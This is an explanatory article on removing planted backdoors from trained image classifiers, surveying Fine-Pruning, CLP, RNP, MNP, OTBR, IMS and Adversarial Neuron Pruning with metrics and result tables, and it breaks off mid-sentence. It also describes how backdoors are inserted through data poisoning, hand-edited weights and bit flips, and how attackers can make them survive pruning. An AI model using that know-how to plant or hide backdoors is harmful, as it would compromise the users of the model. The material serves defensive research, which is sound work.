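# Removing neural-network backdoors by pruning, distillation and adversarial weight perturbation, and how far this depends on model architecture

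## Backdoors and the repair of a trained model

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which training sets so that inputs produce the desired outputs. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in the network, which behaves normally unless the input contains a trigger, a particular pattern, phrase or transformation. Three families of defence try to remove a backdoor after training by altering the weights. Pruning deletes parts of the network. Distillation trains the network to imitate another one that carries less of the backdoor. Adversarial weight perturbation shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the error most, which can expose or weaken the parts that carry the backdoor. Much of this work began with convolutional networks for images, and how far the results hold for other designs, especially transformers,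 is an open question.

### How a backdoor gets in

In the standard example, from *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a system to find US traffic signs in photographs and classify them as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. Some training images showed a stop sign with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note and were labelled "speed limit". "Speed limit" is the target class, the output that the attacker wants for triggered inputs. The trained model classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed limits. On ordinary signs its accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for the same system without the backdoor. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

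Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, a somewhat larger change than in the average, while accuracy on warning signs rose. But a customer has no backdoor-free version of the model to compare it with, and would probably find neither figure suspicious.

Gu and colleagues changed the training data, which is the most studied route. An attacker who can do only that adds poisoned examples to a dataset, and the victim unknowingly trains on them. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, showed on face recognition that this can work even when the attacker knows neither the model nor the rest of the training set. A malicious trainer has more freedom, because the customer sends a description of the network and receives weights, and the trainer can alter any step in between.

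An attacker can also skip training and edit the weights of a finished model. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, did this on four datasets and four architectures. Their backdoors worked on more than 96% of triggered inputs and evaded many existing detection and removal methods. Garg (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, planted backdoors with very small changes to the weights and called those changes adversarial perturbations. Defenders use nearly the same term for a defensive technique. A survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, adds that backdoors can be planted through hardware faults that flip single bits of a stored model.

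Cleaning the training data does not remove a backdoor that an attacker inserted by editing the weights. Methods that work on the weights can be applied however the backdoor was inserted. But they may rely on traces that ordinary data poisoning leaves in a network, and an attacker who sets the weights by hand can avoid leaving those traces.

### Measuring an attack and a repair

Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants.

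A made-up test set of 100 signs has 40 stop signs, 40 warnings and 20 speed limits. An attacker wants the model to label every sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit. Without stickers, the model gets 36 stop signs, 37 warnings and 18 speed limits right, so its clean accuracy is 91%. If the attacker then puts the sticker on the 80 signs that are not speed limits and the model labels 72 of them as speed limits, the attack success rate (ASR) is 72/80, or 90%.

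The 20 real speed-limit signs are left out of the second count because "speed limit" is the right answer for them anyway. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, also left out the target class when they tested on handwritten digits, but for traffic signs they averaged over only the seven classes on which the attack worked best. The formula in the survey by Abbasi and colleagues covers the whole test set. The choice matters most after a good repair. Suppose the sticker no longer has any effect, so the model classifies none of the 80 other signs as speed limits, and it still classifies 18 of the 20 real ones correctly. The ASR is then 0% if the target class is left out and 18% if the whole test set is counted.

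ASR also doesn't measure whether the model now classifies triggered inputs correctly. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large benchmark of attacks and defences on image classifiers, therefore also reports robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to their true class. ASR and robust accuracy cannot add up to more than 100%, but they can add up to much less. If a defence cuts the 72 successes to 4, for an ASR of 5%, and 50 of the 80 stickered signs get their correct label, robust accuracy is 62.5%. The model assigns the other 26 signs to classes that are neither correct nor the attacker's target.

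On two of the benchmark's four datasets, with 10 and 43 classes, most defences restored the true class about as often as they broke the attack. On the other two, with 100 and 200 classes, most restored it less often than they broke the attack. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of classes. Low accuracy on clean images may also be part of the reason. Their standard convolutional network classifies only 57.81% of clean images correctly on the 200-class dataset, and a repair can hardly restore more accuracy than the model had to begin with.

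Wu and colleagues also fold the two main measures into one score, the defence effectiveness rating:

DER = (max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔACC) + 1) / 2

ΔASR and ΔACC are the drops in ASR and clean accuracy that the defence causes. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. If the ASR falls from 90% to 5% and clean accuracy from 91% to 88%, the score is (0.85 − 0.03 + 1)/2 = 0.91.

### What the defender has to work with

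The defender has downloaded a trained model or received one from a contractor, and can inspect and change its weights. The defender also has a clean set, a small collection of trusted examples without triggers, but does not have the original training data or know the trigger. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, compare repair methods under these assumptions, which allow for an attacker who controlled all of training. In BackdoorBench, the clean set for methods that retrain the model is 5% of the training data. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, that is 2,500 images, compared with the 50,000 used to train the original model. Many people are in roughly this position, and Dunnett and colleagues cite an industry survey in which 48.1% of participants used third-party weights.

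A defender in this position cannot compute the ASR. Published ASR figures come from researchers who planted the backdoor themselves and so had the trigger to test with. The defender can measure only clean accuracy, which a competent attacker has taken care to preserve.

Ordinary reuse of a backdoored model does not reliably remove the backdoor either. Gu and colleagues took their backdoored US model and retrained its final layers from scratch on clean Swedish signs, as a user adapting it to a new country might do. The new model scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A network built the same way from a clean US model scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The earlier layers, which were not retrained, had carried the backdoor into the new model. The experiment did not test retraining all the weights, which several repair methods do.

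### Four different tasks

Papers on "backdoor defence" can be about quite different things:

- **Detection** is deciding whether a model has a backdoor at all.
- **Trigger recovery** is working out what the trigger looks like, usually through trigger inversion, a search for an input pattern that reproduces the backdoor behaviour.
- **Filtering** is catching triggered inputs as they arrive, and it leaves the model as it is.
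- **Removal** is changing the model so that the trigger stops working while clean accuracy holds up.

Neural Cleanse, an early defence, looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign every clean image to a given class. It repeats this for each class and flags the model if one class needs an abnormally small patch. STRIP filters incoming images by overlaying other images on each one and checking whether the prediction stays suspiciously constant.

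Pruning, distillation and adversarial weight perturbation are methods for removing backdoors, and a method that does this well may still fail at other tasks, such as detecting them. Fine-Pruning, an early pruning defence, deletes parts of the network that stay inactive on clean inputs. Nguyen and Tran (2020) point out in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* that it does not show whether the model had a backdoor. A defender can therefore run it on a clean model and lose a little accuracy without learning that there was no backdoor to remove.

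The families also overlap. Dunnett and colleagues divide removal methods into pruning and fine-tuning, which is further training on the clean set, and they count distillation as fine-tuning. Both groups include methods that use adversarial weight perturbation. Adversarial Neuron Pruning uses it to choose which neurons to delete, and some fine-tuning methods train the model to withstand it.

### The attacks in the test tables

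Results tables identify each backdoored model by the attack that produced it. These names recur:

- **BadNets**: a small visible patch, such as the yellow square.
- **Blended**, from Chen and colleagues: a pattern the size of the whole image, mixed faintly into the input.
- **SIG**, from Barni and colleagues: a faint wave of light and dark stripes across the image.
- **Clean-label poisoning**: the poisoned images keep labels that look right to a human inspector, as in Turner, Tsipras and Madry (2019), *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*; SIG belongs here too.
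- **WaNet**, from Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*: a slight, smooth warping of the image that adds no new content.
- **Input-aware triggers**, from Nguyen and Tran's paper of 2020: a second network produces a different trigger for each image, and a trigger made for one image does not work on another.

WaNet and the input-aware attack require the attacker to control the whole training process, while the others need only poisoned data. Much of the design effort goes into hiding the trigger from people. In a test by Nguyen and Tran, people trying to tell clean images from warped ones were wrong 28.0% of the time, compared with at most 7.7% for four older kinds of trigger. Hiding the trigger matters less for removal, because a defender who repairs weights has no triggered images to look at.

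Some attacks are harder to remove than others. In BackdoorBench, most defences score well against BadNets, but scores against Blended are low on all four datasets. A defence's average score therefore depends a good deal on which attacks the experimenters chose, and BadNets alone is an easy test.

### The parts that a repair acts on

A "unit" is whatever part of the network a method deletes or perturbs. What counts as one depends on the architecture.

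A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter produces one channel, a map of how strongly the filter responds at each position. In the small digit classifier in *BadNets*, the 16 filters of the first layer turn a 28 × 28 pixel image into 16 channels of 24 × 24 values. Deleting a channel therefore removes one feature detector across the whole image. *BadNets* also reports three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of a traffic-sign model that were active only when the trigger was present, so deleting such neurons looks like a promising way to remove a backdoor.

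Many convolutional networks follow each convolution with BatchNorm, a layer that rescales every channel separately:

y = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β

During training, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the channel over a batch of images; afterwards the network uses stored averages. The weights γ and β are learned, one pair per channel. Setting both to zero makes the channel's output zero, which is a convenient way for a pruning method to disable it. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, y = x + F(x), so information can also bypass the block, even after a unit inside F is deleted.

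A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are pieces of words or square patches of an image, and represents each token as a list of numbers. One position in that list is an embedding dimension. ViT-B/16, the vision transformer in BackdoorBench, uses patches of 16 × 16 pixels and 768 embedding dimensions. Each of its 12 layers has two parts. The first consists of 12 attention heads. For every token, a head computes how much weight to give to each of the tokens, and then takes the weighted average of information from them:

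head output = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

Q, K and V are three learned transformations of the tokens, and d is the length of the vectors in Q and K. The second part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each token separately. It expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072 and then reduces them back to 768. Each of the 3,072 intermediate values is an MLP neuron.

Transformers normally use LayerNorm instead of BatchNorm. The formula has the same form, but μ and σ are computed over the features of a single token rather than over a batch, and γ and β belong to embedding dimensions. Residual connections keep the same width throughout the stack, so every layer reads from and writes to the same 768 dimensions. Deleting an embedding dimension therefore affects every layer, while deleting an MLP neuron is a local change, much like deleting a channel. However, ConvNeXt, which is also in BackdoorBench,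 is a convolutional network that uses LayerNorm.

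## Pruning: choosing which units to delete

Engineers first pruned networks to make them smaller and faster, and found that they could delete a large share of the units with little loss of accuracy. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) applied pruning to backdoors. They reasoned that a network that learns a backdoor without getting worse at its ordinary task must have spare capacity, so deleting the spare units might remove the backdoor. Later pruning defences build on the same idea and differ mainly in how they choose the units. The choice is hard because a defender without the trigger cannot observe which units respond to it.

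### Fine-Pruning step by step

Fine-Pruning has four steps:

1. Run clean images through the network and record the mean activation of each channel in the last convolutional layer.
2. Delete the channel with the lowest mean, then the next lowest, and so on.
3. Measure clean accuracy after each deletion, and stop when it has fallen by more than a set amount.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on the clean set.

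Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer. They argued that later layers encode features sparsely, so deleting a channel there affects the network's behavior more.

They first tested steps 1 to 3 without the fine-tuning, on three backdoored networks, and stopped once clean accuracy dropped by more than 4%. The ASR fell from 99% to 0% in a face recogniser triggered by a pair of sunglasses, from 77% to 13% in a spoken-digit recogniser triggered by a noise pattern, and from 98% to 35% in a traffic-sign detector. The traffic-sign figure is not quite comparable, because that attacker wanted any wrong answer rather than one target class, so every extra mistake on a stickered sign counts as a success for the attack.

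Pruning went through roughly three phases. The first channels deleted were inactive on both clean and triggered inputs, and removing them had no effect. The next were active only on triggered inputs, and removing them lowered the attack success rate without reducing clean accuracy. The last were active on clean inputs, and clean accuracy began to fall as they were removed.

The second phase, when the ASR dropped sharply, began only after 68% to 82% of the layer's channels had been removed. If a defender deleted half the channels and saw no change in accuracy, the model would probably still have a working backdoor. This is why the method continues pruning until clean accuracy falls.

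### The dormancy premise and why Liu and colleagues added fine-tuning

The method assumes that the units the backdoor needs are inactive, or nearly so, on clean inputs and become active when the trigger is present. This assumption can be called the dormancy premise. All three networks use the ReLU activation function, which outputs zero for any negative input and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so a dormant unit in these networks is one that outputs zero.

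Liu and colleagues then found that an attacker who expects the defender to prune can make the network process clean and triggered inputs with the same channels. When the face recogniser was attacked this way, pruning lowered the ASR only after clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. For speech, pruning until the ASR fell to 13% now reduced clean accuracy by 55% instead of 4%. For traffic signs, the ASR stayed high throughout pruning.

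The premise would also fail if a backdoor worked by suppressing units that clean inputs activate, or if it depended on how strongly a unit fires rather than whether it fires. The second is possible because a ReLU output has no upper limit. In both cases the units are active on clean images, so a ranking by mean activation puts them among the last to delete.

Fine-tuning helps against the attacker who anticipates pruning. A ReLU unit computes max(0, w·x + b), and the gradient with respect to w is zero whenever w·x + b is negative. A unit that is silent on every clean image therefore receives no update from fine-tuning, and a backdoor stored there survives. If the attacker moves the backdoor into units that clean images activate, fine-tuning does change those units. Pruning deals with the dormant ones, so the attacker has trouble wherever the backdoor sits. The results, as ASR in per cent,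 mostly bear this out:

| Network and attacker | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary attacker | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Faces, attacker expects pruning | 99.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Speech, ordinary attacker | 77.0 | 43.5 | 2.0 |
| Speech, attacker expects pruning | 78.0 | 52.0 | 0.0 |
| Traffic signs, ordinary attacker | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 |
| Traffic signs, attacker expects pruning | 89.9 | 41.9 | 36.6 |

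The first row fits the explanation badly. If the sunglasses backdoor depended on units that were inactive on clean faces, fine-tuning alone should have left it in place, but fine-tuning removed it completely. Units with a low mean activation may still have been active on a few images, and this may have been enough to change the weights.

Fine-Pruning reduced clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points in these tests, and fine-tuning took minutes on Liu and colleagues' hardware. They also treated the choice of defense as a game in which the defender's score is clean accuracy minus ASR. For speech, the defender does better with Fine-Pruning against both attackers, scoring 0.968 against the ordinary one and 0.986 against the one who expects pruning, compared with 0.555 and 0.468 for fine-tuning alone.

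Even backdoors that were not designed to resist Fine-Pruning can survive it. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models*, tested Fine-Pruning on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training data as the clean set. Fine-Pruning cut the ASR of the input-aware attack from 98.26% to 0.04%, but that of the Blended attack only from 99.92% to 99.26%. Either the Blended backdoor did not depend on dormant channels or pruning stopped before it reached them, and it is impossible to tell which from these figures.

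### Channel Lipschitzness: sensitivity instead of activity

If a trigger changes an image only slightly but changes the output completely, some channels along the way must amplify small differences a great deal. The Lipschitz constant measures this. For a function f, it is the smallest number L for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, apply this idea to each channel separately and delete the channels with high values. Their method is called channel Lipschitzness-based pruning, or CLP.

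Dunnett and colleagues set out the calculation in their survey. A channel's filter becomes a matrix W with one row per input channel and one column per position in the filter's grid. The score is the largest singular value of W, which is the most that W can stretch any vector. Each layer has its own cut-off:

delete the channel if score > mean + λ · (standard deviation)

The mean and standard deviation are calculated over that layer's scores, and the defender chooses λ. CLP needs no images because it calculates the scores from the weights alone.

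To check whether the score is related to backdoors, Zheng and colleagues compared it with the average change in each channel's activation when they added the trigger to an image. The two were strongly correlated. However, Dunnett and colleagues point out in the survey that most channels respond to the trigger to some degree and that the channels do not form two clusters. There is therefore no natural cut-off, and the result depends on λ.

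### Two rules, five channels

Take a made-up layer with five channels, and suppose that the backdoor depends on channel C.

| Channel | Mean activation on clean images | Largest singular value | Place in Fine-Pruning's order | Place in CLP's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 0.10 | 1.1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 0.45 | 2.8 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.9 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 0.90 | 1.2 | 5 | 2 |

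Fine-Pruning deletes A first, and clean accuracy stays at 92%. It then deletes B, and accuracy falls to 87%. This loss exceeds the four-point limit, so pruning stops. C remains, and only fine-tuning can still remove the backdoor.

For CLP, the singular values have a mean of 1.3 and a standard deviation of 0.79. With λ = 1.5 the cut-off is 1.3 + 1.5 × 0.79 ≈ 2.5, so CLP deletes only C. With λ = 2 the cut-off rises to about 2.9 and CLP deletes no channels.

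If the backdoor depended on A instead, Fine-Pruning would remove it by deleting A first, while CLP would rank A last for deletion. Neither rule is better in general, because each is based on a different assumption about what a backdoor does to a network.

### Reconstructive neuron pruning: unlearn, then recover

Both rules above score each channel by a fixed formula. Reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP), which dates from 2023, learns a mask instead, a number between 0 and 1 for each channel. Dunnett and colleagues describe two stages in the survey. The first is training in reverse. The defender changes the weights θ so as to raise the loss on the clean set D, where the loss is the usual measure of how wrong the model's predictions are:

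max over θ of Loss(D; θ)

This damages the network's ability to classify clean images. The backdoor should survive, because clean images do not exercise it, and the damaged network should then lean towards the target class. In the second stage the defender freezes the damaged weights θ̂ and looks for the mask m that best restores clean accuracy:

min over m of Loss(D; m ⊙ θ̂)

The symbol ⊙ means that each channel's weights are multiplied by that channel's mask value. The mask can only scale channels down. If some channels keep pushing clean images towards the target class, scaling those channels down is the way to recover accuracy, so they should end up with low mask values. The defender then returns to the original weights and deletes the channels whose mask values fall below a threshold.

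The argument assumes that the damaged network leans towards the target class. According to Dunnett and colleagues, the evidence for this was a set of feature maps, not tests across diverse settings. Adversarial neuron pruning, an earlier method that also learns a mask, exposes the backdoor by slightly perturbing the weights instead of running a full round of unlearning.

### Magnitude: more weight than the clean task explains

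Networks usually train with weight decay, a constant pressure that shrinks weights the network does not need. A filter with large weights should therefore be doing something useful. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, looked for filters whose weights are larger than their usefulness on clean images can explain. They defined usefulness as the clean loss change:

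CLC = (clean loss with the filter set to zero) − (clean loss with the filter intact)

The same difference, computed on triggered inputs, measures how much each filter contributes to the backdoor. Across six attacks on ResNet18, a common convolutional network, most backdoor filters had larger weights than clean filters with the same CLC. Some filters contributed to both the clean task and the backdoor, which complicates any method that deletes whole channels.

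The MNP method combines three optimisations. In the formulas, nᵢ is the L2 norm of filter i's weights and mᵢ is the filter's mask value.

- Clean suppression raises the loss on clean images while shrinking the weights: max over θ of Loss(D; θ) − μ‖θ‖². This is close to RNP's first stage.
- Weight penalty then learns a mask between 0 and 1 on the suppressed network: min over m of Loss + λ Σ nᵢmᵢ. A large filter costs more to keep, so it survives only if clean accuracy needs it.
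- Clean preserving works on the original network with masks between 1 and 2: min over m of Loss − λ Σ nᵢmᵢ. Filters that matter for clean accuracy get higher values.

The defender adds the two masks and deletes the filters with the lowest totals. In the experiments this meant 30 filters per model.

Li and colleagues found that the weight penalty alone was enough against BadNets and WaNet, but not against some more advanced attacks, whose backdoor filters can have small weights and look like ordinary redundant ones. Clean suppression is meant to expose these filters. Like the weight penalty, CLP may miss them, because the square of a filter's overall size is the sum of the squares of its singular values, so a small filter cannot have a large singular value.

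With a clean set of 500 images (1% of CIFAR-10), MNP cut the ASR of BadNets from 100% to 0.47%, while clean accuracy fell only from 92.43% to 92.11%. Against LIRA, which learns its own trigger, it cut the ASR from 97.78% to 9.72%. MNP did less well when the attacker had poisoned fewer images, seemingly because a weaker backdoor leaves less extra weight to find. With 250 poisoned images, it cut the ASR of BadNets only to 10.40%, and clean accuracy dropped from 92.35% to 85.76%.

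### OTBR: delete too much, then blend the original back in

Pruning must delete enough units to remove the backdoor, but not so many that it ruins the model. Fine-tuning can repair some of the damage, but it needs clean images. Lin and colleagues propose Optimal Transport-based Backdoor Repairing (OTBR), which repairs the model without them.

The selection rule resembles RNP's first stage with the clean images replaced by random noise carrying random labels. After 20 steps of unlearning on this noise, the defender measures how far each unit j has moved from its original weights:

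NWC(j) = ‖θ_unlearned(j) − θ_original(j)‖₁

NWC stands for neuron weight change, and the double bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences. Lin and colleagues observed that the units whose weights change most under noise also tend to be the ones that change most when the network unlearns poisoned images. The defender therefore deletes the units with the highest NWC.

This pruned model has little backdoor left but may also have lost much of its accuracy. On CIFAR-10 under SSBA, an attack that adds a different faint pattern to each image, the pruned model's ASR was 0.02%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.88% to 40.58%. Averaging the weights of the pruned and original models raised accuracy to 89.84% but also raised the ASR to 40.57%.

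OTBR rearranges the pruned model's weights before averaging. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving a quantity from one arrangement to another at the least total cost. For each layer the method solves

min over T of Σ Tᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ

Cᵢⱼ is the distance between the weights of unit i in the pruned model and unit j in the original, and Tᵢⱼ is how much of unit i goes to position j. Each surviving unit sends out the same total amount. Each position in the original receives an amount proportional to its NWC, so the positions most suspected of carrying the backdoor receive the most material from the pruned model. The final weights are a mixture:

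θ_final = λ · θ_transported + (1 − λ) · θ_original

For SSBA the result was 85.27% clean accuracy with an ASR of 9.54%. For BadNets it was 90.11% and 1.08%.

Lin and colleagues tested defences on 16 combinations of attack and dataset, drawn from seven attacks and three datasets. They counted a defence as successful if the attack success rate ended below 20% and clean accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points. OTBR succeeded in all 16 combinations, while CLP, the other method that uses no data, succeeded in 2. All the tests used one architecture, PreAct-ResNet18, and a poisoning ratio of 10%.

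A defender with no clean images cannot measure clean accuracy, so they cannot tell whether the repair went too far. They have to rely on published recommendations for the share of units to delete and the value of λ. In tests on BadNets, deleting 5% to 25% of the units worked, as did values of λ between 0.4 and 0.8, so there is some room for error, at least on that attack.

### IMS: learning a mask together with its inverse

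*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) introduces Invertible Masking using Selection (IMS), which learns a mask that deletes backdoor channels and an inverse mask that keeps those channels and deletes clean ones. Unlike the methods described so far, IMS chooses units by also testing what the network does when the suspect units stay and clean ones are removed.

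An exact inverse would split the network into two halves, and neither might work. IMS therefore gives each channel two learned numbers between 0 and 1. The first, a, decides which of the two versions keeps the channel, and the second, s, decides whether both may keep it:

mask = σ(k(a − 0.5)) + s · σ(k(0.5 − a))

inverse = σ(k(0.5 − a)) + s · σ(k(a − 0.5))

σ is the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and k = 20 makes it behave almost like a switch. For a channel with s = 0 and a = 0.9, the mask is σ(8) ≈ 1 and the inverse is about 0, so only the repaired model keeps the channel. With s = 0 and a = 0.2, the values are reversed and only the other version keeps it. With s = 1, both formulas give exactly 1 whatever a is, so the channel belongs to a backbone that the two versions share. In practice, most channels were shared, and 0.16% to 13% were open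 to deletion, depending on the network and dataset.

The defender first sets the masks so that, on clean images, the masked model's predictions match the original model's and the inverse-masked model's predictions differ from them. Training then alternates between two steps. In the first, the defender searches for a change to each clean image that alters the original model's prediction and makes the inverse-masked model give the same new prediction. The inverse-masked model lacks the channels that serve only the clean task, so the change has to act through the remaining channels, and it serves as a stand-in for the unknown trigger. In the second step, the defender adjusts a and s so that the masked model classifies the changed image as it did the clean one.

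Dunnett and colleagues tested IMS on 288 backdoored models, which covered eight attacks, four convolutional architectures, three datasets and three poisoning ratios. They also ran a small trial on vision transformers. For the convolutional networks, the median results were as follows, with the ASR first and then the percentage of the original clean accuracy that the defence cost:

| Clean images per class | Fine-Pruning | RNP | IMS |
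|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29.5 / 3.2 | 71.1 / 0.0 | 5.6 / 17.3 |
| 10 | 6.0 / 6.2 | 80.6 / 0.0 | 4.7 / 9.8 |
| 100 | 12.4 / 0.4 | 80.6 / 0.0 | 4.2 / 6.5 |

IMS had the lowest median ASR in every row and restored the true class of triggered images more often than the other pruning methods, but it also lost more accuracy. The paper calls the extra loss marginal, which is hard to accept for the first row, where IMS lost about a sixth of the model's accuracy and Fine-Pruning lost about a thirtieth. With ten images per class, Fine-Pruning came close to IMS on ASR and lost less accuracy.

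IMS also failed in some cases that the medians don't show. Dunnett and colleagues tested it against three attacks on ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet with bigger pictures. It worked about as well as on other datasets against two of them, but for BadNets, which is usually easy to remove, the ASR was still 92.4% with the smallest clean set and 63.0% with the largest. They nevertheless concluded that IMS performs similarly on ImageNette and elsewhere. The method can also be sensitive to its settings. On German traffic signs under the input-aware attack, increasing the weight of the penalty on s from 10 to 15 raised the ASR from 1.1% to 52.1%.

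### Comparing the rules

CLP and OTBR need no data, and the others need a clean set. Lin and colleagues gave each of those methods 2,500 images from CIFAR-10, and Li and colleagues gave them 500. Both groups tested BadNets and Blended on similar 18-layer residual networks with 10% of the training data poisoned. The figures are clean accuracy followed by ASR, in per cent:

| Method | BadNets, in Lin and colleagues | Blended, in Lin and colleagues | BadNets, in Li and colleagues | Blended, in Li and colleagues |
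|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.32 / 95.03 | 93.47 / 99.92 | 92.43 / 100.00 | 92.15 / 99.99 |
| Fine-Pruning | 91.31 / 57.13 | 93.17 / 99.26 | 81.45 / 25.31 | 83.26 / 76.44 |
| CLP | 90.06 / 77.50 | 91.32 / 99.74 | 91.54 / 1.34 | 90.61 / 1.67 |
| RNP | 89.81 / 24.97 | 88.76 / 79.74 | 91.09 / 0.54 | 91.53 / 1.33 |
| MNP | not tested | not tested | 92.11 / 0.47 | 91.79 / 0.87 |
| OTBR | 90.11 / 1.08 | 92.01 / 1.64 | not tested | not tested |

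CLP almost eliminates the Blended backdoor in one set of experiments and has no effect on it in the other. CLP uses no clean data, so the size of the clean set cannot explain the difference. Part of the gap may arise because the two groups trained their own models, with architectures that differ in detail. Tuning is another likely cause, since Lin and colleagues used the default settings of BackdoorBench, while Li and colleagues adjusted the rival defences "to obtain best performance against different attacks".

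RNP's results are also consistent with a cut-off that deletes too little in some networks and too much in others. In the IMS experiments, RNP typically did not reduce accuracy but left the backdoor working. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, Lin and colleagues found that it reduced average ASR to zero but also lowered average clean accuracy from 56.31% to 28.38%.

Fine-Pruning performs better than its age would suggest, and Dunnett and colleagues concluded in their survey that most newer methods do not improve substantially on two early ones. But Fine-Pruning has an advantage in these comparisons because it fine-tunes after pruning, while CLP, RNP, MNP and IMS only delete units. Its scores are therefore weak evidence of how well mean activation works for choosing units.

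The results under default settings are the more realistic guide for a defender, because tuning a method to each attack requires measuring the attack success rate (ASR) at each setting, which can't be done without the trigger.

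## Adversarial weight perturbation: finding the units that misfire most easily

The pruning rules above rank units by their activity on clean images, the size of their weights or their response to unlearning. Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) ranks them by how much damage a small change to them can do. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, started from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them, but altered the network instead of the images. They searched for the small changes to its units that cause the most mistakes on clean images, and in backdoored networks those changes tended to set off the backdoor with no trigger present.

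### Perturbing a unit

ANP gives every unit two extra numbers, δ for its weights w and ξ for its bias b. If h stands for the outputs of the previous layer, a ReLU unit then computes:

output = ReLU((1 + δ) · (w·h) + (1 + ξ) · b)

All of a unit's weights share one δ, so changing δ makes the unit respond more strongly or more weakly to the same pattern. δ and the corresponding number for the unit's bias must both stay between −ε and ε, where ε is the perturbation budget. With ε = 0.4, no weight or bias can change by more than 40%.

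The defender then looks for the worst changes to all the units at once, using the clean set D:

max over δ, ξ in [−ε, ε] of Loss(D; (1 + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b)

There are far too many combinations to try them all, so the search follows the gradient, which gives the direction in which changing each δ and ξ raises the loss.

### Drift towards the target class

Wu and Wang ran this search on three ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. One was clean, one had a BadNets backdoor and one had an input-aware backdoor. All three made more mistakes as the budget grew, but the backdoored networks made more than the clean one at every budget. The backdoored networks put most of their misclassified images into the target class, while the clean network put many images into a class unrelated to any attack.

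The backdoor itself seems to cause the sensitivity to perturbation, at least in this architecture and dataset. Class imbalance was another possible cause, since a perturbed network might predict the largest class more often even without a backdoor. BadNets relabels poisoned images as the target class, which therefore had 7,250 training images while every other class had 4,750. Wu and Wang tested this explanation by training a clean network on equally unbalanced data, with genuine images of the target class making up the difference. Under perturbation, its error rate was close to that of the ordinary clean network, and it predicted the target class much less often than the BadNets network did. A network with a SIG backdoor, trained on balanced classes, also tended to misclassify images as the target class when perturbed. A defender could also use this tendency to detect a backdoor, but ANP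 uses it only to choose units.

Wu and Wang use the dormancy premise to explain the drift. On clean images, a dormant backdoor unit's input to the ReLU may be only slightly negative. A small change to the unit's weights and bias can push that input above zero, so that later layers receive part of the signal that normally comes only with a trigger.

### One unit by hand

Suppose a clean image gives a unit a weighted sum of 0.5, and the unit's bias is −0.6. The total is −0.1, so the unit does not fire. The most harmful change within a 40% budget raises the weighted sum to 0.7 and shrinks the bias to −0.36. The total is now 0.34, so the unit fires. On an image with the trigger, the weighted sum might be 3.0, and the unit would fire without any perturbation.

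ANP deletes a unit by setting its mask value m to 0, which removes the weights but keeps the bias, because removing the bias as well could do extra harm to clean accuracy. During the search the weights are multiplied by m + δ instead of 1 + δ, so even a fully masked unit gets back up to 40% of its weights:

| Situation | Weighted sum | Bias | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.50 | −0.60 | −0.10 | 0 |
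| Clean image, perturbed | 0.70 | −0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Clean image, masked and perturbed | 0.20 | −0.36 | −0.16 | 0 |
| Triggered image | 3.00 | −0.60 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| Triggered image, masked | 0 | −0.60 | −0.60 | 0 |

With its weights masked, the unit stays silent in both cases. The perturbation serves as a substitute for the missing trigger.

Many harmless units also have totals just below zero. Activating one of them hardly changes the network's predictions, so it adds little to the loss and ANP tends not to delete it. This is the main difference from Fine-Pruning, which deletes dormant units regardless of what they do when they fire. The search can also amplify units that are already active, so the procedure does not strictly require dormancy, although the explanation relies on it.

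### Learning the mask

By Wu and Wang's count, ResNet-18 has 4,810 units. If each is either kept or deleted, there are 2⁴⁸¹⁰ possible masks. They therefore let each mask value take any value from 0 to 1, which makes gradient descent possible, and solve

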